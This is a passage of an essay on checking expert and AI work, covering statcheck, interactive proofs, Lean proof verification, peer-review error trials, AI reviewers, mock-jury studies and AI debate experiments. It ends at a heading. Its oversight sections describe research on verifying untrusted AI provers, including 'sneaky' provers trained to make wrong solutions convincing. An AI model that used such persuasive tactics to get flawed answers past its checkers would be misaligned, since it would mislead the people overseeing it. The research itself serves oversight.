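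A free program called statcheck does something similar for p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Anyone can recalculate the p-value from two other numbers that papers normally report, the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size). The program finds these numbers in the text and repeats the calculation, allowing for rounding. With 28 degrees of freedom, a test statistic of 2.0 gives a p-value of 0.055. A paper that reports this as "p < .05" still passes, because the unrounded statistic might have been 2.05, which gives 0.0498. With a reported statistic of 1.9, the paper would fail, because no number that rounds to 1.9 gives a p-value below 0.05.

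In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on about 258,000 results from eight journals. Half of the papers with results it could read contained at least one p-value that did not match the other numbers reported with it. In one paper in eight, the mismatch was large enough to change whether a result was significant. These larger errors were more common among results reported as significant, which may mean that researchers are slower to question results they like.

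Statcheck misses some results and raises false alarms. When Nuijten and colleagues compared it with a careful manual search of 49 articles, it detected only about two-thirds of the results that people had found. It missed most results in tables and any that were not in the standard format. It flagged 7.2% of the results it detected, against 4.3% in the manual search, partly because it ignored legitimate corrections for running many tests. In a 2025 thesis, Pleunes used AI to extract the numbers, which let statcheck handle results in other formats and automated GRIM as well.

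### Questions that a false claim will probably fail

GRIM and statcheck catch only errors that happen to make the reported numbers inconsistent. Someone who invented 28 ratings and averaged them correctly would pass. In the 1980s, computer scientists began to design checks that a false claim is likely to fail however cleverly its author defends it. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier, who asks randomly chosen questions.

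In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can always tell. If they are the same, she has to guess, and the chance that she is right ten times in a row is (½)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. He still cannot see the colours, and skill at lying does not help her as long as she cannot see or predict the coin toss.

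That 0.1% is the chance that a false claim passes, not the chance that an accepted claim is false. If only 1,000 of 100,000 claims are true, about 97 of the 99,000 false ones will pass, and about 9% of the accepted claims will be false.

Adi Shamir showed around 1990 that a single prover in an interactive proof can convince a verifier with limited computing power of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class that a debate can settle. But the method needs an exact mathematical description of the whole computation, and AI tasks often include steps that only a person can judge, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) say in *How to Avoid Debate* that this limitation led researchers to add a second prover. Debate then relies on one of the two provers being truthful, but *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points out that oversight matters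 most when we do not know whether any AI model is trustworthy.

Chen and colleagues proved that one prover can be enough if the result is robust, meaning it would stay the same if a small share of the human judgements were wrong. To get a false result accepted, the prover has to misreport more than that share of the judgements, so random checks will probably find a lie. If the share is 5%, 60 random checks find one about 95% of the time, whether the task involves a thousand judgements or a million. Their protocol also uses a more conventional proof that the prover combined the judgements correctly.

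If the conclusion depends on every judgement being right, the verifier may have to check them all. Chen and colleagues think it is natural to require robustness, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake could overturn has little value anyway. That seems right for a survey of evidence but less so for a contract, where a single bad clause can be ruinous. The verifier must also be able to describe the task as a definite procedure, which an expert's client often cannot do.

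### When the verifier is a person

The classical theory assumes a verifier who never makes mistakes, while Zhang and colleagues study checking by a person who sometimes does. In their main example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and compares the times with the original records. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a preset level, but rejects it if any check fails.

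Let *q* be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and *c* the smallest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so a false claim passes each check with a probability of at most

*1 − c(1 − q)*

A true claim is certain to be accepted only if every check goes right. Even if the AI system answers every question properly, the guaranteed chance of acceptance after *n* checks is only *cⁿ*, where *c* is the person's reliability on each check. The table shows the effect for checks that miss half of false claims, using an invented figure of 95% for *c*.

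| Checks | False claim accepted if the person never errs | False claim accepted if the person is 95% reliable | True claim accepted if the person is 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% at most | 52.5% at most | 95% at least |
| 5 | 3.1% at most | 4.0% at most | 77% at least |
| 10 | 0.1% at most | 0.16% at most | 60% at least |

Human error barely weakens the protection against false claims, but it can lead reviewers to reject true ones. A person who requires a claim to pass ten checks may reject four in ten true claims. Adding checks also leaves less time and attention for each one, which lowers *c*. The right number of checks therefore depends on how much harm comes from accepting a false claim and from rejecting a true one, as it does for any reviewer who raises false alarms.

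Whether a reviewer's challenge works also depends on how likely each check is to expose an error. If a schedule has 200 requirements and one conflict, a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. The organiser would need about 600 random checks to have a 95% chance, so going through all 200 once would be better. Zhang and colleagues apply their formulas to a scheduling review and find that it needs more checks than the organiser can make.

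Some calculations allow a much better check, which is likely to reveal even a single error. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised one for multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The verifier multiplies the claimed product by a random column of zeros and ones. The verifier then multiplies the second original matrix by the same column, multiplies the first matrix by the result, and compares the two answers. If any entry in the claimed product is wrong, the answers differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compared doing five of these checks with multiplying the matrices directly, giving the person the same total effort for both. They wanted to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. The five checks met both targets, accepting at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91.1% of true ones. Direct multiplication missed the first target, at 6.2%, because the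 person was more likely to make a mistake in such a long task.

But the researchers assumed how hard each task would be for a person. When they halved the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication, that method also met both targets. They have not tested the model on people. Their simulations used a second AI model as the verifier. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for only some pairs of models. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

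### Proofs that a computer checks

One way to avoid human slips is to have a computer check the work. Lean is a programming language in which an author can write a mathematical theorem and every step of its proof. A program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Writing such proofs was extremely tedious until very recently, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), so few mathematicians did it. AI systems now do much of the writing.

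The most famous example so far is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that they can. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then wrote and verified the proof in Lean in 17 more hours. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, anyone can rerun the check, so people can confirm the mathematics without trusting OpenAI or following the argument.

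The kernel guarantees that the theorem in the file follows from the axioms, but not that it is the theorem people wanted. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls checking this the crucial part of verification that humans must still do. According to the description of the Lean files in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, one theorem states that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. A person has to confirm that the formal definitions of "smooth" and "energy" have their usual meanings, and that the theorem matches the official prize problem. It corresponds to the version called statement C, which allows an outside force, a detail that someone who read only a headline could easily miss.

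Getting the statement wrong is a real danger. In January 2026, members of a Lean forum discussed an earlier claim to have solved the same problem. Tomas Skrivan said the formal statement behind it looked wrong to him, and pointed out that it defined a solution's time *T* as a real number (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). The prize problem is about solutions that last forever. Mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions exist for a short time, so a statement that required a solution only up to some finite *T* could be true and easy to prove without settling the prize problem.

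An author can also cheat in the file itself, for example by adding a false axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks when the author might be malicious, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this case. In the strictest check, a trusted person writes the theorem in a separate file, and a tool called Comparator tests the submitted proof against it. According to Reservoir, an online directory of Lean packages, a proof that passes has the same statement as the trusted file, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. The person must still trust the kernel and the other software, and must have written the right theorem. Writing the right theorem usually requires a mathematician, but it is far less work than checking the proof.

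A proof can pass all of these checks and still be horrible to read. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had a Lean-verified proof about a related set of fluid equations by 22 August. Buckmaster said the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent was "the most horrendous I have ever read".

### Training AI systems to write for a weaker reader

Most of what people ask of AI systems is in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check, so the answer needs to be legible, meaning that a reader can follow it well enough to spot an error. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary training can make answers less legible. They rewarded a model only for correct answers to primary-school maths problems. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible.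 Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the prover for solutions that the verifier found convincing, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions. Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, and the contractors got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although their judgements were not used in the training. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as before any training, and many more of them were correct.

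The improvement came with a loss of accuracy, which the researchers called a legibility tax. The model got about 60% of the problems right, compared with about 80% for the one trained only on correctness. The method also needs problems with known answers, so it is unclear how well it would work on questions that nobody can answer yet. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch because their flaws grew subtler, although that result comes from a pilot with design weaknesses.

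Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. One learned only to solve the problems, and the other learned to rewrite each solution so that a weaker model could check it, without changing the answer. The rewriting model lost reward if it made a wrong answer look convincing. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, against 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. The idea is promising, but Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

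A more capable model can still write reasoning that a weaker model can use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models the opening part of a larger model's reasoning and recorded how often they could then reach the right answer. Among 12 larger models, the more accurate ones tended to help less, but the correlation was only −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking tied for third on accuracy and ranked first for helpfulness. This test measured how well the reasoning helped a weaker model finish a problem, which is different from helping it find a mistake. The researchers found some connection between the two for mathematics and logic, and a weaker one for reasoning that depended on facts.

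### Work without a decisive check

Nearly all these successes involve mathematics or arithmetic, and critics fairly object that most expert work is different. No calculation can settle whether a recession will come next year, whether a drug caused a particular injury or whether a research plan is worth ten years of funding. An institution that accepted only checkable work would reject some sound judgements, and might push its experts towards questions that are easy to check but unimportant.

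Defenders answer that an expert can nearly always make some of the work checkable. A forecaster can give a probability and a date so that others can score the forecast later, though that won't help a reviewer who has to decide now. An expert on causes can list every study and what it measured, which would have immediately exposed the problem with the mineral oil study in *Joiner*. A researcher can name in advance a result that would make the team abandon its plan. The reviewer can then see which parts must still be taken on trust and get a second opinion on those. This is good advice, but those parts often include the hardest question, which in *Joiner* was the combined weight of the studies.

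Authors may also learn to pass the check with work that is still wrong. Nuijten and colleagues encourage researchers to run statcheck on their own manuscripts, which helps them correct honest mistakes, but dishonest authors can run it too. How much this matters depends on how closely the check is tied to the claim. If a theorem's formal statement is right, an author can satisfy Lean only by proving it. Random questions limit a dishonest author to a known chance of success, provided the author cannot predict them. Most checks that a bank or a journal can run are more like GRIM, where a failure is strong evidence of a fault but a pass is only weak evidence that the work is sound, so a reviewer who approves everything that passes is still mostly trusting the author.

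## Does finding errors take more knowledge or a defined check?

Journals choose peer reviewers for knowing the subject, so if expertise matters most, reviewers should find most of the serious faults in a paper. If a defined check matters more, experts should miss faults that nobody has told them to look for, and a newcomer with a precise list should find some of them. Medical journals have tested both predictions, often using papers with deliberate errors.

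### What expert reviewers miss

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented report on a migraine drug, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who replied missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. Reviewers who recommended rejection found only 39% of the major errors, while the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%.

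Fiona Godlee and colleagues got a similar result that year in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*. They added eight weaknesses to a paper the *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Reviewers who had to sign their reports found no more than anonymous ones, and hiding the authors' names made no difference. This is weak evidence against the view that motivation determines how many errors reviewers find, although a signature is a weak incentive compared with a bonus.

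The largest of these trials, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), also tested training. Schroter, Black and colleagues put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials and sent the reports to about 600 *BMJ* reviewers at intervals of several months. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-taught package, and a control group received no training.

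Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that, across all the groups, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the errors. Reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, a flaw in how researchers assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. The team warned editors especially about errors concerning a study's context, which reviewers tended to miss.

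Training helped briefly. On the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, against 2.13 for the control group. By the third paper, the differences had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for each group's initial performance. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials with evidence up to April 2022, estimates that reviewers find 3.25 of nine errors with training and 2.7 without, but reports little confidence in that estimate.

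Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. For the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group did so, compared with 76% of the control group. Rejection was the right answer, but all the papers in the trial were very poor, so it cannot show whether trained reviewers had become better at telling good work from bad or just more willing to reject.

These trials probably understate what reviewers can notice. A reviewer who has found biased randomisation has enough reason to reject the paper, and Schroter and colleagues suspected that some stopped looking at that point. Stopping early may matter little to an editor who only has to accept or reject the paper, but it matters more in a bank, where the model will go into use once the developers have fixed whatever the validator listed.

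Several reviewers should find more errors than one reviewer would. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66% of the errors. In practice some errors are easy to find and others are nearly invisible, so a panel gains less than that. Still, readers notice different things. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each checked 100 trial reports for contradictions, and a senior colleague checked their work. They agreed on 479 discrepancies, 62% of which had been noticed by only one of the three scientists. On average, each scientist had caught about 46% of the total.

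The planted-error trials show that an expert asked for a general opinion will usually fail to mention most of the serious errors. They do not show that knowledge is useless, because none of them included a lay group for comparison. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with long training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews.

### A checklist in the hands of novices

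Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, gave a narrower task to people with less experience. They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Of these, 89% were physicians and about two-thirds had some training in appraising trials, so they were hardly laypeople. Each completed an online training module, then used a tool called COBPeer to assess one manuscript, and was asked to spend no more than half an hour on the assessment.

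COBPeer covers eight areas from CONSORT, a standard list of what a trial report should contain. These include how the authors generated the random sequence and who knew which treatment each patient was getting. The tool divides each area into specific points, which the novice marks as present or missing. If any point is missing, the whole area counts as incomplete.

The novices also compared the trial's primary outcome, the main measure used to judge the treatment, with the one in the public register. Researchers are supposed to register this outcome in advance. If they change it after seeing the data, they can pick whichever measure makes the treatment look best.

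The 119 manuscripts were the versions originally submitted to 24 medical journals, so the researchers could compare the novices with the journals' own reviewers, an average of 2.5 per paper. The researchers counted a fault as found by the journal's reviewers if any of them had raised it in the first round. Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers, who combine the results of many trials, supplied the correct answers. These pairs called an area incomplete only if the gap would obstruct their work.

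The novices flagged 86% of the incompletely reported areas, compared with 20% for the usual reviewers, and 61% of the switched primary outcomes, compared with 11%. They also raised more false alarms: their specificity was 61% on reporting, compared with 77% for the usual reviewers, and 77% on switched outcomes, compared with 98%.

The usual reviewers therefore objected to 23% of the sound areas and 20% of the faulty ones, so their comments on these eight areas gave essentially no information about whether the reporting was complete. Similarly, the Florida judges excluded sound and flawed experiments at the same rate.

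Usual reviewers also did worse than the deference baseline, which is to approve everything. Each manuscript had nine verdicts, including the outcome check, for a total of 1,071, and 650 of the items were sound. Someone who approved everything would have been right on an average of 5.46 of the nine items per manuscript. The usual reviewers were right on 5.03 and the novices on 6.39. Compared with usual reviewers, the novices found 272 more faults and raised 110 more false alarms.

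The averages hide large differences between items. The table shows how often each group flagged faulty and sound items.

| Item | Novices: faulty | Novices: sound | Usual review: faulty | Usual review: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 89% | 5% | 11% | 12% |
| How authors generated the random sequence | 76% | 15% | 34% | 23% |
| Switched primary outcome | 61% | 23% | 11% | 2% |
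| Who was blinded | 57% | 24% | 20% | 16% |
| Numbers of patients at each stage | 92% | 79% | 18% | 21% |
| Harms | 97% | 92% | 10% | 25% |

The novices were excellent on trial registration but flagged nearly everything on harms, so an editor would learn almost nothing from their verdict on harms. The rule about missing points may explain some of this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice wrongly marks a point as missing 10% of the time. An area with one point then produces a false alarm 10% of the time, but an area with eight points produces one 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57). The gap had already appeared in the training module, where every answer on trial registration was right, compared with only 41% on harms and 32% on patient numbers.

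The novices and the journals' reviewers had different tasks, so the trial doesn't show that novices review better than experts. The novices had one job and a tool built for it, and they knew they were in a study. Nobody had asked the journals' reviewers to check these areas, and they had the rest of the paper to consider. Separating the effect of expertise from that of the task would also require experts using COBPeer and novices working without it. I expect experts with the tool would do best, but the trial had no such group. The faults were also gaps in reporting, so a manuscript could pass all nine checks by clearly describing a worthless trial.

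### Suggesting a check and assigning one

In two randomised trials, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) found no clear evidence that sending a checklist to a journal's ordinary reviewers is enough to improve reporting (*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*). For half of the manuscripts, the journal emailed the reviewers ten important items, with a short description of each, and asked them to check that the authors had covered them. Among 243 published trial reports, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not. Among 178 published trial protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

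Giving reviewers the missing information did not help either. Speich and colleagues cite a trial in which journals sent reviewers the primary outcome from the public register, but the published papers matched the register no more often than before. Missing information therefore cannot be the only reason reviewers overlook switched outcomes.

Reporting was more complete when one person was assigned to check specific items. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomised 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. For 12 of them, a PhD student who had spent two years studying reporting guidelines checked eight CONSORT items and wrote a list of precise requests, which the editor sent to the authors with the ordinary reviews. After revision, the papers he had checked adequately reported 7.01 of the eight items on average,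 against 5.68 for the others. The trial was tiny, and the researchers had to estimate scores for the six papers that the journal rejected. But it measured whether faults were corrected, which planted-error trials cannot do.

The student was an expert on the checklist but not on the medicine in each paper. His checks took 87 minutes per manuscript, about three times the time limit for Chauvin's novices. He also asked for specific changes that an author could hardly misunderstand, such as naming the software that produced the random sequence.

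Reviewers in the email trials may have noticed some faults that authors then left in, but other evidence makes this unlikely to be the main reason faults remained in the published papers. *Do reviewers and editors detect inadequate descriptions of treatments?* examined whether papers described a treatment well enough for someone else to repeat it. Reviewers and editors missed most of the problems, but when they raised one, authors fixed it about two-thirds of the time. At least for simple omissions, noticing the problem seems to be harder than getting it fixed, unlike at JPMorgan.

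Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested the two views against each other more directly. They randomised papers at a Spanish medical journal, *Medicina Clínica*, to four groups, all with two clinical reviewers. One group had only these reviewers, one also had a statistician, one had a letter suggesting a reporting checklist to the clinicians, and one had both the statistician and the letter. Two evaluators who did not know the groupings scored each of 115 papers before and after review on a scale from 36 to 180.

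Adding a statistician raised the improvement by 5.5 points, while suggesting a checklist raised it by 0.9, which could be chance. This is good evidence for expertise, though the gain was modest on such a long scale. No group received a third clinician, so some of the benefit may have come from having another reader. But the largest gains were in quantitative methods, clarity of results and study design, where one would expect a statistician to help. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined this trial with another by the same team at the same journal and also found a benefit from adding a statistician.

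Like Blanco's student, the statistician knew what to look for, while the clinicians had a general brief and an optional document. It is therefore hard to say how much of the statistician's advantage came from knowledge and how much from having a definite role.

Assigning somebody to find errors is not enough if the assignment is vague. According to an editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, 260 readers who had been warned of discrepancies in a clinical trial report missed 95% of the 39 it contained, and most found none. An instruction to "look for contradictions" leaves a reader to guess which of several hundred numbers to compare. In COBPeer, the novices had to compare one sentence of the manuscript with one entry in the register.

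### Judging a whole paper

Less experienced reviewers can also do well without a checklist if they are chosen carefully. For *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) recruited students and recent graduates, nearly all from five leading US universities, to review unpublished machine-learning papers. Of the 134 people who submitted a review, the researchers chose the 52 who wrote the best ones. Those 52 joined about 3,000 regular reviewers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, with a senior researcher to answer their questions.

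Senior reviewers who did not know which group had written each review rated the newcomers' reviews 2.26 on average on a three-point scale, compared with 2.08 for the regular reviewers' reviews. Only about 12% of the newcomers had the publications and reviewing experience that ICML required of people who volunteered to review. A sample of someone's reviewing may therefore be a better guide to how well they review than their credentials, which is relevant to Goldman's question of how to choose an expert.

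The newcomers had several advantages, however. They handled three papers each instead of 5.4, nearly always on subjects they had asked for, and their reviews were about two-thirds longer, which may have impressed the raters. Three-quarters had already published something, so the knowledge gap was small. The experiment also didn't count errors, so a long, courteous review could score highly even if it missed a fatal flaw.

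Real laypeople can also do something useful, but much less. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers asked 233 people without a psychology doctorate to predict whether each of 27 well-known findings had held up when other researchers tried to repeat it. Participants given a plain description of each study were right 59% of the time. Another group, also told how strong the original evidence was, was right 67% of the time.

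For comparison, Michael Gordon and colleagues found in *Predicting replicability* (2021) that markets in which researchers bet on replication outcomes were right for 73% of 103 findings. The studies differed, and a market pools many people's opinions, so the six-point gap only roughly indicates how much expertise adds. Seeing one summary of the evidence improved the laypeople's accuracy by about as much. But a prediction that a finding will fail does not tell its author what to correct. These laypeople could help a journal decide which papers to examine more closely, but they could not examine the papers themselves.

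### AI reviewers

AI systems can now review far more papers than people can in the same time. AAAI, a large annual AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in 2026 an AI review in addition to the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

The system works partly by defined checks. It examines a paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It can run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it criticises and revises its own draft. When the researchers planted errors in published papers, the system caught substantially more of them than a language model that simply wrote a review. This fits the evidence from human reviewers. However, the full system also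 had better tools and more computing time, so the division into stages may not explain all of the improvement.

The conference also surveyed authors and reviewers, who rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, but respondents thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among the reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

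These are opinions from people who chose to answer, and nobody had a list of the true errors in the real submissions. Authors liked the AI reviews more than reviewers did. Only 14% of reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, perhaps because it mostly confirmed what they thought or because they disregarded it.

An earlier benchmark, SPOT, did have such a list. Guijin Son and colleagues (2025) collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of its objections matched a known error. Some of the other objections may have been correct. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figures are a poor guide to what current systems can find.

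AI can also give reviewers feedback on their reviews. At ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, in which an AI system commented privately on nearly 19,000 reviews. It prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, pointed to passages that might already answer their questions, and flagged rude remarks. Of the reviewers who got feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% in the control group.

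That is a much stronger response than the emailed checklists seem to have produced, perhaps because the feedback was about a specific sentence the reviewer had just written. But the system was designed not to suggest new criticisms, so it probably couldn't help reviewers find errors they had missed. It more likely reduced false alarms by showing reviewers that the paper had already dealt with their objection. The trial did not measure either effect.

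### What a check can reach

A defined check works best when the fault is something missing or two things that don't match. The reviewer needs to know where to look and what counts as a failure, which is why the novices did so well on trial registration. The arithmetic tests for impossible averages work the same way. JPMorgan's reviewers skipped this kind of check when they did not compare the new model's results with the old one's.

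Other faults require judgement about whether a method is good enough, and the knowledge needed may come from outside the paper's field. Many trials keep the next patient's treatment assignment in a sealed envelope so that doctors cannot steer particular patients towards it. A novice with a checklist can see whether the paper mentions envelopes. A statistician who has worked on trials would ask whether they were opaque and numbered, because some doctors have held envelopes up to the light. Someone who has worked on the ward might know that the nurse opening the envelopes also chose which patients to approach.

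Experts can turn some of this knowledge into new checks. Once a statistician has written "were the envelopes opaque?" on the list, a novice can ask it. It is much harder to write a check in advance for whether a study chose the right comparison, or whether its result makes sense given everything else known about a disease. The *BMJ* reviewers were weak on context even though they were experts.

One error in the retracted *Lancet* study of hydroxychloroquine falls between these extremes. The study reported 73 deaths among Covid-19 patients in Australian hospitals up to 21 April 2020, when the whole country had recorded only 67. Anyone could have compared the two numbers, but no standard checklist included that comparison, and the readers who thought to make it knew how few Australians had died.

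## Do opposing arguments lead weaker judges to the truth?

The impossible death count in the *Lancet* study was obvious once somebody had pointed it out. Defenders of the adversarial trial expect the same to happen in court, where an opposing expert finds the flaw and jurors only have to recognise it. Researchers can test this by varying both the quality of the science and whether an opponent challenges it. If a challenge makes jurors distrust sound and flawed science equally, they will reject more bad evidence but also more good evidence, and will be no better at telling the two apart.

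### Jurors who hear both sides

Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera tested this in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008). Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. In some versions, nobody contradicted this expert. In others, a prosecution expert gave opposing testimony that either addressed the defence expert's methods or didn't discuss them. Jurors convicted more often when there was an opposing expert, regardless of whether the defence expert's research was sound or the opponent had discussed its methods. The opposing expert had made them sceptical of expert testimony in general.

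Recognising a flaw may not be much easier than finding it, because jurors may first need to understand why the flaw matters. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (2009), Bradley McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Nunez had 248 members of the public read about a study presented at a child abuse trial. Readers rated the study lower if it had no control group, but not if it had a confound or an experimenter who could have influenced the participants. Jacqueline Austin and Kovera later found, in *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (2015), that a lawyer's informed questions could make jurors more sensitive to a missing control group, which was already the flaw that lay people noticed best.

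The way an expert explains the flaw may matter too. Angela Jones and Kovera reported in 2015 that an opposing expert did make jurors more sensitive to a study's quality if the expert also used a visual aid. In *Battling to a Draw* (2021), Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett found that a defence expert can neutralise a prosecution expert's fingerprint evidence. The defence expert had influence, but such an expert might neutralise a true match just as well as a false one.

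### Early experiments on debate and critics

AI researchers can measure accuracy directly, because they choose questions with known answers. Most of their early experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, to create an information gap. In two papers from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people too little time to read a story and showed them arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. The arguments did not make people more accurate, even when each side could reply to the other.

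Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with longer, interactive debates between people who had read a story that the judges could not see. The debaters could quote from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which one adviser argued for an assigned answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that many consultancy errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

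Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were 88% accurate after debates, compared with 60% unaided, and weaker AI judges were 76% accurate, compared with 48%. Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected more persuasive arguments for both sides.

The gains were much less consistent when judges could see everything the debaters saw. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks, as well as on questions about stories hidden from the judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the answer the consultant argued for. But on tasks without a hidden text, judges who saw a debate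 were not reliably more accurate than judges who answered alone.

Other researchers tried a simpler kind of opposition, in which a critic points out flaws in an answer and nobody defends it. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read an AI model's criticisms. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these false bugs than the model did alone.

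### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the debates about stories had no strong view before they started, but real reviewers often do. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Each judge answered, went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant (all GPT-4o), and then answered again.

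Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Surprisingly, consultancy hurt judges with mainstream views most, lowering their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. The consultant talked them out of a right answer in 22.9% of their sessions, compared with 8.6% in debate. For sceptics, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

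Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying "50%" would have scored 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancy.

### Why consultancy is easy to beat

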